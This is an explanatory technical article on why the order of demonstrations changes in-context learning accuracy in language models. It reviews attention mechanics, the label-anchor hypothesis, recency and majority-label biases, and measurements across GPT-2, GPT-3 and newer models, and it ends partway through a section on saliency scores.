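# Demonstration order and label tokens as information anchors in in-context learning

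## In-context learning, label tokens and attention

In-context learning means getting a language model to perform a task by putting solved examples in its prompt. The model's weights don't change, whereas ordinary machine learning would use the same examples to adjust them. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) described the procedure for GPT-3, OpenAI's model with 175 billion parameters. In the paper's few-shot setting, typically 10 to 100 solved examples precede a new case, and the model continues the text. Brown and colleagues left open whether a model learns a new task this way or only recognises one that it met in training, and the term "in-context learning" covers both possibilities.

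Each solved example is called a demonstration, and the order of the demonstrations can affect accuracy. Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, found that some orders of the same four examples gave over 85% accuracy on a sentiment task, while others gave about 50%, which is chance. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Label Words are Anchors*, proposed that the label tokens collect information from each demonstration and supply it to later layers. They did not propose this to explain order effects, and whether it can explain them depends on how a transformer processes a sequence.

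### One prompt in two orders

Take a sentiment task with two positive and two negative demonstrations. In order A the positive ones come first:

```
Review: Beautiful film. Sentiment: Positive
Review: The greatest musicians. Sentiment: Positive
Review: Subpar acting. Sentiment: Negative
Review: Redundant concept. Sentiment: Negative
Review: Amazing. Sentiment:
```

In order B they come last:

```
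Review: Subpar acting. Sentiment: Negative
Review: Redundant concept. Sentiment: Negative
Review: Beautiful film. Sentiment: Positive
Review: The greatest musicians. Sentiment: Positive
Review: Amazing. Sentiment:
```

The fixed wording, "Review: … Sentiment: …", is the template. A token is the unit of text that the model processes, a word or a piece of one. The label token states a demonstration's label, here "Positive" or "Negative". Where a label word spans several tokens, Wang and colleagues use the first. "Amazing" is the query, the new input whose label the model must predict. The final position is the last token of the prompt, the colon after the last "Sentiment", where the model outputs its prediction.

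Four demonstrations have 24 possible orders. With two positive and two negative labels, these orders fall into six label patterns of four orders each. Order A has the pattern PPNN and order B has NNPP. Swapping "Beautiful film" and "The greatest musicians" in order A changes the order but not the pattern. The distinction between order and pattern matters for telling explanations apart.

At the final position, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, about 50,000 for GPT-3. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) turns this into a classification by taking the probabilities of the label names alone and rescaling them to sum to one. If "Positive" gets 0.30 and "Negative" gets 0.20, the rescaled probabilities are 0.60 and 0.40, and the answer is "Positive".

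Accuracy records only which label was more probable. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, use a finer measure called the margin, which is the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other label, in natural-log units (nats). In the example the margin is ln(0.30/0.20), or about 0.4 nats. A margin of 2 nats means the correct label is about seven times as probable as the other. Reordering the demonstrations can change the margin a lot without changing the answer, as long as the margin stays on the same side of zero, but even a small change can flip the answer if the margin was close to zero. The effect of order on accuracy therefore depends partly on how close the margins were to zero.

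### From tokens to a prediction

The models discussed here are decoder-only transformers, networks that predict each token from the ones before it. As Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues explain in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), such a model first replaces every token with a vector, its embedding. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions, and a feedforward block (also called an MLP), which works on each position separately. Each block adds its output to the vector at each position. Qwen3-4B, one of the models that Gao and Gao study, has 36 layers, each with 32 attention heads.

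The running vector at a position is called its residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel, which does no processing itself but keeps whatever one layer adds available to later layers unless one of them deletes it. After the last layer, a matrix converts the residual stream at the final position into one score per vocabulary token, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities.

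Wang and colleagues call the layers nearer the input "shallow" and those nearer the output "deep". The deep layers start around the midpoint, so in GPT2-XL, which has 48 layers, they are layers 25 to 48. The terms refer only to a layer's position, not to how sophisticated its computation is.

Since the feedforward blocks never mix positions, anything in the demonstrations that affects the prediction has to travel through attention. An attention head computes three vectors from the residual stream at each position, using three learned matrices: a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. (This query vector exists at every position and is a different thing from the query at the end of the prompt.) The weight that position *i* gives to position *j* is

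$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}\right)}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp\left(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d}\right)}$$

where *d* is the length of the query and key vectors. This is the softmax again: it makes every weight positive and makes the weights sum to one. The head then adds up the values, each multiplied by its weight, passes the sum through an output matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream at *i*. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two halves of this operation are separable. Queries and keys settle which positions a head draws on, and values settle what it copies from them. A change of order could act on either half.

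### Where the sequence comes in

The sum in the formula runs only over positions up to *i* because of the causal mask, which lets a token draw information only from itself and earlier tokens. As *StableMask* (2024) describes, the model adds this mask to the scores before the softmax, which gives later tokens a weight of zero.

In order A of the running prompt, the mask lets the label token after "Beautiful film" draw only on that review and the template words around it. In order B, the same label token comes third and can also draw on two complete negative demonstrations, so its residual stream may differ even though the word and its review are the same. The mask also means that a demonstration that comes first has identical internal states in all six orders that begin with it. The query cannot alter any demonstration's states either, so Wang and colleagues compute the label tokens' states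 once and reuse them for new queries.

Position signals are the other entry point. A raw transformer with neither a mask nor a position signal is insensitive to rearrangement, because the score between two tokens depends only on their content. Older models such as GPT-2 add a learned vector for each position to the token's embedding, so position becomes part of the residual stream from the start. Many recent models use rotary position embedding, which Chen, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Matrix Implementation for Rotary Position Embedding*, call a core component of modern transformers. It rotates each query and key by angles that grow with position. If *R* with a subscript stands for the rotation at that position, then

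$$(R_m q) \cdot (R_n k) = q \cdot (R_{n-m} k)$$

so only the distance between the two tokens enters the score. The rotation leaves the values alone. In order A the two "Negative" tokens stand closest to the final position, and in order B the two "Positive" tokens do. Even if every label token held exactly the same content in both orders, a head at the final position could weight them differently.

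Removing the position signal would not make a decoder-only model insensitive to order, because the causal mask remains. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (2023) proves that the first layer of such a model can recover absolute positions from the mask alone. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but it does not show that training finds them.

The mask also lets every later token attend to the first token, which can attend only to itself. Since the softmax weights must sum to one, a head with nothing relevant to copy must still attend to something, and in trained models this is commonly the first token. A position that receives attention in this way is called an attention sink. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, found that on a typical prompt almost 80% of the attention in Llama 405B went to the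 marker that opens the sequence.

An invented example shows how the attention sink interacts with the labels. Suppose one head at the final position attends only to the first token, which is the sink, and the four label tokens. If the sink scores 3, each "Positive" 2 and each "Negative" 0, then after the softmax the sink gets 54% of the attention, the two "Positive" tokens together 40% and the two "Negative" tokens 5%. If the sink's score drops to 1, the shares become 14%, 76% and 10%. The ratio between the labels stays the same, but the head copies far more label information. A position signal could change that ratio by adding to a single label token's score, and an increase of 0.7 would double that token's weight relative to the others.

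The first token of the running prompt is the same in all 24 orders, and later tokens cannot affect its state. Reordering the demonstrations can therefore change how much attention this sink receives but not its state.

### Testing a mechanism

High attention to a token is weak evidence that the token matters. The token contributes its attention weight times its value vector to the head's output, and that vector may be tiny. In a head of Gemma 7B that Barbero and colleagues examined, the attention sink had the smallest value vector of any token, so the head could attend to it heavily with almost no effect on the output. A correlation between attention and predictions also doesn't show that the attention causes the predictions. If a head attends to "Positive" tokens whenever the model answers "Positive", the attention may cause the answer, or some earlier computation on the query may cause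 both. Wang and colleagues report correlational evidence for the deep layers, but for the shallow layers they intervened by cutting the attention from label tokens to the preceding text and observing the change in the output.

Cutting a connection is one form of ablation, which removes a component's contribution to see what changes. The simplest version replaces the component's output with zeros. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider it slightly more principled to use the component's average output over many prompts, since zero has no special meaning inside a network. Ablation can understate a component's importance because other heads sometimes partly compensate for a removed one.

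Activation patching replaces an internal state with the corresponding state from a run on another prompt. *PatchLens* (2026) breaks it into three runs: one on the source prompt, one on the target prompt, and one on the target prompt with a single state copied from the source. For instance, one might replace "Beautiful film" with a negative review of the same length, keep its label, and copy the label token's state from this altered prompt into the original. If the answer shifts as it does for the altered prompt, the copied state carries at least part of the difference. Copying from a working prompt into a broken one tests whether a state is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and copying in the other direction tests whether it is necessary.

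Some patches succeed regardless of what the model has learned. Gao and Gao prove that if two prompts differ only in their label tokens, copying those tokens' keys and values from one run into the other at every layer must reproduce the first run's answer exactly. This holds even for a transformer with random weights, because every other position starts with the same embedding and receives the same inputs at each layer. Only narrower patches are informative, such as those limited to a band of layers or to keys without values.

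Patching is harder to set up when the demonstrations are reordered. Gao and Gao use pairs of prompts that match token for token outside one span, whereas orders A and B match at almost no position. An experimenter has to choose whether to copy the state of the third label token or that of the label token after *Beautiful film*. The second option moves a state to a different position from the one where the model computed it.

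### What an explanation through label tokens must show

Orders A and B contain the same labelled examples, and so the same evidence about what "Positive" and "Negative" mean. A classifier that used only that evidence would classify "Amazing" the same way in both. Gao and Gao remark that the order of demonstrations should not affect a model that stores them in a memory. In their tests, however, shuffling twelve demonstrations left the mean margin unchanged but moved the margin by more than a nat on half of the prompts.

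An explanation based on label tokens therefore has to identify where order affects the model's computation. Order could affect how the model forms the label tokens' states, since the mask gives each label token a different set of predecessors. It could also affect how the final position uses those states, since they lie at different distances from it. Or order could act through the template words or the reviews instead, in which case anchoring might correctly describe how the model classifies but explain little about the effect of order.

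These routes predict different errors. If heads at the final position favour nearby label tokens, order A should produce too many "Negative" answers and order B too many "Positive" ones. If this bias depends only on the labels' positions, swapping "Beautiful film" and "The greatest musicians" should not change the answers, because the label pattern stays PPNN. If order instead changes the information in the label tokens, the swap can change the answers, and the errors need not favour the last label.

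The remaining requirement is a prediction of what happens when an experimenter blocks the proposed route. The meaning of the result depends on what is measured. Blocking attention to the label tokens may well sharply reduce accuracy in both orders, which would show that the model needs them for the task. To show that they carry the order effect, the intervention has to shrink the difference between order A and order B while leaving the model able to classify.

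## How reordering changes accuracy, and which changes are predictable

To measure the effect of order, Lu and colleagues took four sentences, two positive and two negative, from SST-2, a dataset of film-review excerpts. They ran all 24 orders on GPT-2 models of 0.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-3 models of 2.7 to 175 billion. Some orders gave over 85% accuracy, while others gave about 50%. GPT2-XL, the 1.5-billion model, passed 90% on its best orders, close to the accuracy of supervised models trained on more than 60,000 examples. By contrast, changing the random starting point in supervised fine-tuning typically gives a standard deviation in test accuracy of less than one percentage point.

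Larger models varied less, but only on some tasks. In a wider experiment with several sets of demonstrations, GPT-3 175B's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.6 points on SST-2 but 7.3 points on Subj, which asks whether a sentence is subjective or objective. Adding demonstrations raised GPT-2's accuracy but did not reliably narrow the spread. Lu and colleagues concluded that order sensitivity is probably fundamental to in-context learning, whatever the number of demonstrations. They could test only a limited number, because GPT-2's context window holds only 1,024 tokens.

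### Good orders do not carry over

An order that works well on one model can work poorly on another, so a user can't reliably find a good order on a small model and reuse it on a larger one. One order gave 88.7% accuracy on GPT2-XL but 51.6% on GPT2-Large, which has about half as many parameters. Lu and colleagues also ranked the 24 orders by accuracy on each model and compared the rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree and around 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation between the 2.7-billion and 175-billion-parameter versions of GPT-3 was 0.05.

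They then repeated the comparison for the six label patterns (PPNN, PNPN and so on), since a pattern might transfer even if a particular arrangement of sentences doesn't. The correlations between models again looked random.

These correlations are weaker evidence than the drop from 88.7% to 51.6% between the two GPT-2 models, which is far too large to be explained by noise. Two unrelated rankings of six items often correlate at 0.4 or more in either direction by chance. If the orders barely differ in accuracy on the 175-billion-parameter model, as its small spread on SST-2 suggests, their ranking there may be mostly noise, which would pull any correlation towards zero.

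### Lopsided predictions

Lu and colleagues found that most of the bad orders led the model to give nearly every query the same label. On a test set that is half positive and half negative, a model that answers "Positive" on a share *p* of the queries can't exceed an accuracy of 0.5 + min(*p*, 1 − *p*). If it answers "Positive" 90% of the time, its accuracy is at most 60%. An accuracy of 50% can therefore come from random guessing or from giving every query the same label.

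Lu and colleagues used this to choose good orders without any extra labelled data. They prompted the model with each candidate order and let it continue the text, so that it wrote new inputs in the same format. They pooled these inputs into a probing set *D* and threw away the labels that the model had generated, since those might be wrong. Under each order *m*, the model then classified every input in *D*. If ŷ with subscripts *i* and *m* stands for its answer on input *i*, the share of answers that went to label *v* is

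$$p_m^v = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i} \mathbb{1}\left[\hat{y}_{i,m} = v\right]$$

and the global entropy score of the order is

$$\text{GlobalE}_m = -\sum_{v} p_m^v \log p_m^v$$

With two labels, an even split scores 0.69, a 90:10 split scores 0.33, and a constant answer scores 0. The method keeps the four highest-scoring orders of the 24. Across eleven classification datasets and all model sizes, these orders gave an average relative improvement of 13% over unselected ones, which would turn 60% accuracy into about 68%. A second score, LocalE, computes the entropy of the label probabilities for each input and averages the results, so it penalises overconfidence instead of imbalance. Selecting orders by LocalE gave an improvement of 9.6%.

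GlobalE scores orders without using correct answers, so a model that answered at random, half "Positive" and half "Negative", would get the top score. The score can therefore find accurate orders only if the inaccurate ones tend to produce lopsided predictions. Its success is the best evidence in the paper that lopsided prediction is the main failure. The SST-2 results indicate how far this explanation holds. The oracle in the table is the average of the four orders that did best on the evaluation data itself, so it is a slightly generous upper limit.

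| Model | All orders | GlobalE's four | Oracle's four | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 0.1B | 58.9% | 63.8% | 73.5% | 34% |
| GPT-2 0.3B | 61.0% | 78.7% | 85.5% | 72% |
| GPT-2 0.8B | 74.5% | 84.8% | 88.9% | 72% |
| GPT-2 1.5B | 66.8% | 81.8% | 86.1% | 78% |
| GPT-3 2.7B | 78.0% | 80.2% | 89.8% | 19% |
| GPT-3 175B | 93.9% | 93.9% | 94.7% | 0% |

For three of the GPT-2 models, choosing an order by balance alone closes about three quarters of the gap between an average order and a very good one, but for GPT-3 2.7B it closes a fifth. Either that model's orders differ in ways other than balance, or the probing inputs it wrote did not represent real reviews well.

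High entropy is also the wrong target when the true labels are unevenly distributed. *In-Context Example Ordering Guided by Label Distributions* (2024) proposes choosing the order whose average predicted distribution is closest to the known label frequencies, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. When those frequencies are equal, this is the order with the highest entropy, computed from average probabilities instead of counted answers. The method raised accuracy and reduced variance across 13 datasets and nine models of 0.7 to 13 billion parameters.

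### Which label the model favours

GlobalE detects an imbalance but doesn't predict its direction. Zhao and colleagues did that for GPT-3, and traced the direction to three biases.

When GPT-3 2.7B was tested on ten sets of four SST-2 demonstrations, with each set in every possible order, its accuracy ranged from 54.3% to 93.4% on reordering alone. Order also had a large effect with only two demonstrations. The model scored 88.5% when a negative review came before a positive one and 51.3% when the same two reviews were reversed.

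Majority label bias is a tendency to predict the label that appears most often in the prompt. Zhao and colleagues found that accuracy often fell when they went from no demonstrations to one, because this bias led the model to keep repeating that demonstration's label. The bias depends on which demonstrations the prompt contains, so reordering them can't change it.

Recency bias is a tendency to predict labels that appear late in the prompt. After two positive demonstrations followed by two negative ones (PPNN), the model strongly favoured "Negative". After three positive demonstrations followed by one negative (PPPN), it still answered "Negative" on nearly 90% of queries. The bias also appeared outside classification. On LAMA, a test of factual completions such as "Obama was born in", the model overused the answers of the first and second demonstrations by 8.5 and 8.3 percentage points, and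 those of the third and fourth by 14.3 and 16.1.

Common token bias is a model's tendency to predict words that were frequent in its training text. On DBPedia, which sorts encyclopedia entries into 14 equally common classes, GPT-3 predicted "book" eleven times as often as "artist". The frequency of a class name on the web correlated with how often the model predicted it (*r* = 0.67). The order of the demonstrations doesn't influence this bias, but the bias determines the model's baseline predictions, which the order then shifts.

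Zhao and colleagues found that the three biases together usually just shift the output. For one sentiment prompt, the model answered "Positive" far too often, but raising the cut-off for "Positive" from a probability of 0.5 to 0.68 would have given 94% accuracy. The model still ranked positive reviews above negative ones, and only the cut-off was off, by ln(0.68/0.32), or about 0.75 nats, in log-odds. This observation motivated their correction, which calibrates the output probabilities.

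### Measurements on newer models

Most of these numbers come from models of 2019 and 2020. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, repeated the measurement on fourteen open models of 0.5 to 27 billion parameters and on OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, and asked how the effect of order compares with the effect of choosing different demonstrations. (Their account of the earlier work says that GPT-3 relied too much on early examples, which is the reverse of what Zhao and colleagues found.)

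For each task, they drew ten sets of demonstrations and applied the same ten shuffles to each, giving a ten-by-ten grid of accuracies. Order sensitivity is the standard deviation across shuffles of one set, averaged over the sets. Selection sensitivity is the standard deviation across sets under one shuffle, averaged over the shuffles. Order sensitivity averaged 1.97 percentage points and selection sensitivity 2.25, so accuracy varied only about 14% more when every demonstration was replaced than when the same ones were reordered. For GPT-5-nano, order sensitivity was slightly higher than selection sensitivity, at 2.3 points against 2.0.

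An average of two points is much smaller than the spreads in the GPT-2 experiments, but order sensitivity varied widely by model and task. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model had a sensitivity of 8.8 points on DBPedia and 1.0 on AG News, a task with four news topics. GPT-5-nano had a sensitivity of 6.1 points on DBPedia and 0.9 on naming the location of a news story. Gemma-3-27B had a sensitivity of 0.5 points on DBPedia.

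Chance may partly explain the smaller figures, because the test set had 500 items. If switching between two equally good orders changed whether the model was right on 10% of the items, chance alone would give a standard deviation of about one point. But chance can't explain the large effects, because orders that did well on one set of items also did well on another. When Li and colleagues picked the best of 128 orders on a separate development set, the Llama model's DBPedia accuracy rose from an average of 32.6% to 63.7%, close to the 64.3% it reached with the best order chosen in hindsight.

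Their comparison also bears on label patterns. Before shuffling, they sorted every classification set by label, and the sets contained twice as many demonstrations as there were classes. If each set had two demonstrations per class, the same shuffle produced the same label pattern in every set. The 2.25 points would then include variation from changing the examples while the pattern stayed fixed, so knowing the pattern would not be enough to predict the accuracy.

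Li and colleagues also report that good orders did not transfer between GSM8K and MATH, two sets of mathematics problems. The best shuffle for one gave average accuracy on the other. This result is less informative than it sounds because they defined the shuffle relative to alphabetical order, and there is little reason why putting the alphabetically third problem first should help on both sets.

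Order can have a large effect even in very short prompts. *OptiSeq* (2025) tried all six orders of three demonstrations and found that accuracy varied by about 17 points for classification and about 12 points for generating sequences of software calls. On AG News, the best order differed from query to query and between models, including Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a Granite code model.

#### Do the three biases survive?

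Models still clearly favor particular answers when given eight demonstrations. In *Beyond Performance*, Reif and Schwartz (2024) measured this preference on 279 tasks with Llama-2, Mistral and Falcon models by dividing the standard deviation of per-class accuracies by the overall accuracy. This ratio was at least 0.6 with two demonstrations or none, and still around 0.4 with eight. On a balanced two-class task, a ratio of 0.4 could mean 98% accuracy on one class and 42% on the other. Instruction tuning lowered the ratio, but it often moved the average output probabilities further from an even split.

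Majority label bias also appears in recent models, most strongly when all the demonstrations have the same label. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave six base models of up to 8 billion parameters eight demonstrations with one label, then queries whose correct answer was the other label. When the task was to tell dogs from cats, accuracy was 12% or less, compared with 51% to 86% with balanced labels. Replacing one of the eight demonstrations with one from the other class raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 0% to 42%. With balanced labels, Pythia-1B's accuracy on dog queries had a mean of 56% and a spread of 35 points, while Qwen3-8B's had a mean of 86% and a spread of 7 points. All the scored queries belong to one class, so the effect of a bias towards either label is not offset by queries from the other class.

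Recency bias is less universal than the GPT-3 results suggested. In *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, Guo and Yuan (2026) tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3.5-9B-Base alongside three models that don't generate text from left to right. They arranged SST-2 demonstrations in several orders, including alternating (PNPN) and grouped (PPNN). With eight alternating demonstrations, Llama-3 answered "positive" on 91% of queries and Qwen3.5 on 88%. The last label in these prompts was "negative" and the two labels were equally frequent, so neither recency nor a majority label can explain the preference for "positive". Llama-3's accuracy was close to 50%, far below GPT-3 175B's on the same dataset. The bare template, in which only the word "Answer:" follows each sentence, may have contributed. Liu found that putting the prompt in a chat format reduced but didn't eliminate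 the single-label failure in one instruction-tuned Llama model.

The choice of label words mattered more than their arrangement. Guo and Yuan kept the sentiment demonstrations but replaced the labels with other pairs of opposites. With "strong" and "weak", Llama-3 chose "strong" for 59% of queries. With "kind" and "cruel", it chose "kind" for 99%. Arrangement could reverse a weak preference for one label but not a strong one. The models almost always chose "circle" over "square", however the demonstrations were arranged. With "ancient" and "modern", alternating demonstrations made Llama-3 answer "ancient" 98% of the time, while grouped or shuffled ones led the models to answer "modern" more often than "ancient".

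Much of this preference exists before the model reads any demonstrations. Across all five models, the label that was more probable without demonstrations also dominated the predictions after demonstrations were added in 33 of 45 cases. Word frequency was a worse predictor. When one label word was at least 2.5 times as common as the other, the more common word dominated in only 7 of 14 cases, no better than chance. The frequency explanation that fitted GPT-3 on DBPedia therefore doesn't seem to be general.

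One pattern in these data was the opposite of what a recency effect would produce. With "true" and "false" as alternating labels, Llama-3 gave "true" as 79% to 91% of its answers when the number of demonstrations was even, from ten demonstrations upwards. When the number was odd, only 28% to 44% of answers were "true", even though those prompts ended in "true" and contained one more "true" than "false". A model that continued the alternation would behave this way, answering "true" after "true, false, true, false" and "false" after one more "true". Guo and Yuan saw no such switching in the grouped arrangement, where there is no alternation to continue. If this reading is right, the effect of order depends on the whole sequence of labels and not only on how recent each one is.

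### Prompts with many demonstrations

Longer context windows let researchers test whether order matters less with more demonstrations. In *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024) randomly shuffled the demonstrations in each prompt and counted how many predictions changed. On all their classification datasets, shuffling 1,000 demonstrations changed less than half as many predictions as shuffling ten. This contradicts the view that order sensitivity doesn't depend on the number of demonstrations, at least for the Llama-2-era models they studied.

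Order can still matter when a prompt contains many demonstrations. Two random shuffles of 1,000 demonstrations resemble each other because each spreads every label through the prompt and ends with a small sample of the whole. Sorting the demonstrations by label removes this mixing. Bertsch and colleagues sorted them this way on Clinic-150, a task with 151 kinds of user request. This made little difference with few demonstrations, since most labels appeared only once or twice, but with 1,169 it lowered a Llama-2 model's accuracy by 25.7 points.

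*Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* (2024) tested another systematic arrangement, ordering demonstrations by their similarity to the query. Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1 70B did equally well whether the most similar demonstrations came first, came last or were scattered at random. In classification, the three average scores were between 0.534 and 0.539. This rules out a general benefit from ordering by similarity, but order could still matter, because some random orders could have been good and others bad while their average stayed the same.

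*Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (Chung, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared five random orders of the same demonstrations, using up to 128 of them. In classification, accuracy varied little between orders. In mathematics, where each demonstration included a step-by-step solution, the variation tended to grow with the number of demonstrations, though unevenly. In a repeat with new demonstrations, the standard deviation on geometry problems rose from 0.8 points with 16 demonstrations to 1.6 with 90 for Qwen2.5-14B, and from 3.6 to 6.3 for Llama 3.1 8B. On number theory, Qwen3-14B's standard deviation was 0.9 with 16 demonstrations and 0.8 with 128.

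Some of this variation is predictable. Chung and colleagues represented each demonstration as a point in an embedding space, where similar texts lie close together, and measured how sharply the path from one demonstration to the next turned. Orders with sharper turns had lower accuracy (*r* = −0.55). They then arranged the same demonstrations into smooth orders, with gentle turns, and jagged orders, with sharp ones. With 16 geometry demonstrations, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 80.4% on the smooth order and 72.7% on the jagged one, but with 128 the difference was only 0.6 points. Order therefore still affected a strong reasoning model at the end of 2025. The solutions in these demonstrations have no fixed label tokens, so an explanation of order effects based on label tokens would not directly cover them.

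### Does the scoring method exaggerate the effect?

Lu and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues both scored classification by comparing the probabilities of the label names instead of having the model write an answer freely. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, showed that such scoring can greatly exaggerate the effect of a prompt's wording. With probability scoring, Gemma-2's accuracy on a set of multiple-choice science questions ranged from 25% to 90% across twelve templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the model wrote its answers and a second language model judged them, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. Human annotators agreed closely with the judge.

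Hua and colleagues varied the instructions and the answer format, not the order of demonstrations, so their result doesn't apply directly to reordering. A new template can lead a model to phrase its answer differently, which makes the probabilities of the listed options a poor guide to what it would have written. Reordering doesn't change the template, and every demonstration shows the model the expected format.

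Order effects also persist in written answers. Guo and Yuan let the models generate text and searched it for either label. This avoids a known error in which a tokeniser splits "toxic" into two tokens and a scorer that reads only the first marks a correct answer as invalid. The models still gave near-constant answers. Chung and colleagues also scored their mathematics experiments by the final answer in the model's text. Probability scoring may well inflate particular measurements of order sensitivity, but it doesn't cause the whole effect.

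### How a shared push can give unpredictable accuracy

Zhao and colleagues measured which label an order favours and found that model after model is biased towards recent labels. Lu and colleagues measured how accurate each order is and found that label patterns such as PPNN rank differently on each model. These findings on GPT-2 and GPT-3 can both hold because accuracy depends on the combined effect of all the biases towards one label or another, and is highest where they cancel. The same recency bias can therefore affect accuracy differently on each model.

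It helps to write the log-odds of "Positive" over "Negative" for a query *x* under an order π as a sum:

$$\ell(x, \pi) = e(x) + c + r(\pi) + u(x, \pi)$$

Here *e* is the evidence in the query, *c* is the model's baseline bias toward one label word over the other plus any effect of how often each appears in the prompt, and *r* is the effect of the sequence of labels, including recency. *u* is every other effect of order for this model, this set of demonstrations and this query. The model answers "Positive" when the sum is above zero.

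Two imaginary models have the same recency bias, a push of 0.8 nats towards the label of the last two demonstrations. Model 1 also has a standing preference of 0.8 nats for "Positive", and model 2 has an equally strong one for "Negative". We assume that the evidence is spread evenly between 0 and 2 nats in positive reviews and between −2 and 0 nats in negative reviews, and we leave *u* out for now.

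| | Total push under PPNN | Accuracy | Total push under NNPP | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0 | 100% | +1.6 | 60% |
| Model 2 | −1.6 | 60% | 0 | 100% |

Under NNPP, model 1 wrongly labels 80% of the negative reviews "Positive", so it answers "Positive" on 90% of all queries. Under PPNN, its preference for "Positive" and its recency bias cancel. Model 2 has the opposite preference, so its biases cancel under NNPP instead. The best pattern for one model is therefore the worst for the other, although recency affects both identically. Real models have a mixture of standing preferences, so the rankings of patterns could look random across models even if every model had the same recency bias.

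The same sum explains the lopsided answers under bad orders, since a large total push in either direction produces them. It also explains why the best order can vary between queries, as *OptiSeq* found. An order that pushes towards "Positive" helps on positive reviews and hurts on negative ones, even if the order doesn't interact with a review's content in any special way.

The direction in which a model's answers shift is easier to predict than the effect on accuracy. In a model with recency bias, moving the negative demonstrations to the end should produce more "Negative" answers. Whether accuracy rises or falls depends on *c*, which has to be measured for each model and each pair of label words. Even the direction isn't certain for an untested model, given Llama-3's behaviour on alternating labels.

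The remaining term, *u*, is harder to determine. If order only shifted the dividing line, correcting the shift should make all orders about equally accurate. Lu and colleagues found that calibrating GPT2-XL's outputs raised accuracy considerably but left the variance between orders high. This suggests that order does more than shift the line, but doesn't prove it, because the calibration estimates the shift from dummy inputs and may be wrong. Guo and Yuan provide clearer evidence. They took 45 conditions in which a model gave nearly constant answers and, in each one, subtracted the average log-odds of the test queries. The answers became balanced in all 45. Accuracy recovered in 36, so those failures were shifts of the dividing line. In the other nine, the log-odds carried no usable information about the query even after the correction, so the model had lost the ability to tell the classes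 apart.

Label words and models also varied across the nine cases, so these cases don't show that order caused the loss. Swapping two demonstrations with the same label is a more direct test. The swap leaves *c* and *r* unchanged, so any change in the predictions must come from *u*.

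## The label-anchor hypothesis and its original tests

If swapping two demonstrations with the same label changes the model's answer, the new order must have changed some internal state that reaches the final position. The label tokens are the leading candidate because of a hypothesis that Wang and colleagues presented at EMNLP in December 2023. They proposed that label tokens gather information from the demonstrations in the shallow layers, and that the model extracts this information from the label tokens in the deep layers to make its prediction. They called the label tokens "anchors" because of this double role.

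Either half of the hypothesis could be true without the other. The label tokens might gather information that no later layer uses, or the final position might use only the label word itself, "Positive" or "Negative", and nothing the label token gathered about the review before it. Wang and colleagues therefore tested them separately, on GPT2-XL and on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters.

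The original tests used four classification tasks: SST-2, AG News, TREC and EmoContext (EmoC). TREC involves sorting questions into six types, such as those about a person, a location or a number. EmoC involves labeling the emotion in the last message of a short chat as "Happy", "Sad", "Angry" or "Others". Each prompt had one demonstration per class in random order, so the SST-2 prompts had two demonstrations. The results are averages over five random seeds.

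### Saliency scores

Wang and colleagues first estimated how much each attention connection contributes to the answer. Their saliency score for layer *l* multiplies the attention weights by the gradient of the loss:

$$I_l = \sum_h \left| A_{h,l} \odot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A_{h,l}} \right|$$

Here *A* is the attention matrix of head *h*, ℒ is the model's loss on the correct label, and ⊙ multiplies the two matrices entry by entry. Apart from its sign, each product approximates how much the loss would change if that connection were removed. With an attention weight of 0.4 and a gradient of −0.1, removing the connection would raise the loss by about 0.04. The absolute value discards the sign, so a connection that raises the loss gets the same score as one that lowers it by the same amount.

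They then averaged the scores over three groups of connections. *S*<sub>wp</sub> covers connections from any earlier token into a label token, *S*<sub>pq</sub> covers those from the label tokens to the final position, and *S*<sub>ww</sub> covers the rest. An invented example has one head and a five-token prompt made up of "Superb", "Positive", "Dull", "Negative" and a final colon.

| Connection | Attention | Gradient | Saliency | Group |
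|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superb → Positive | 0.6 | −0.5 | 0.30 | wp |
| Superb → Negative | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 | wp |
| Positive → Negative | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 | wp |
| Dull → Negative | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.20 | wp |
| Positive → colon | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.04 | pq |
| Negative → colon | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 | pq |
| Superb → Dull | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 | ww |
| Positive → Dull | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 | ww |
| Superb → colon | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.02 | ww |
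| Dull → colon | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | ww |

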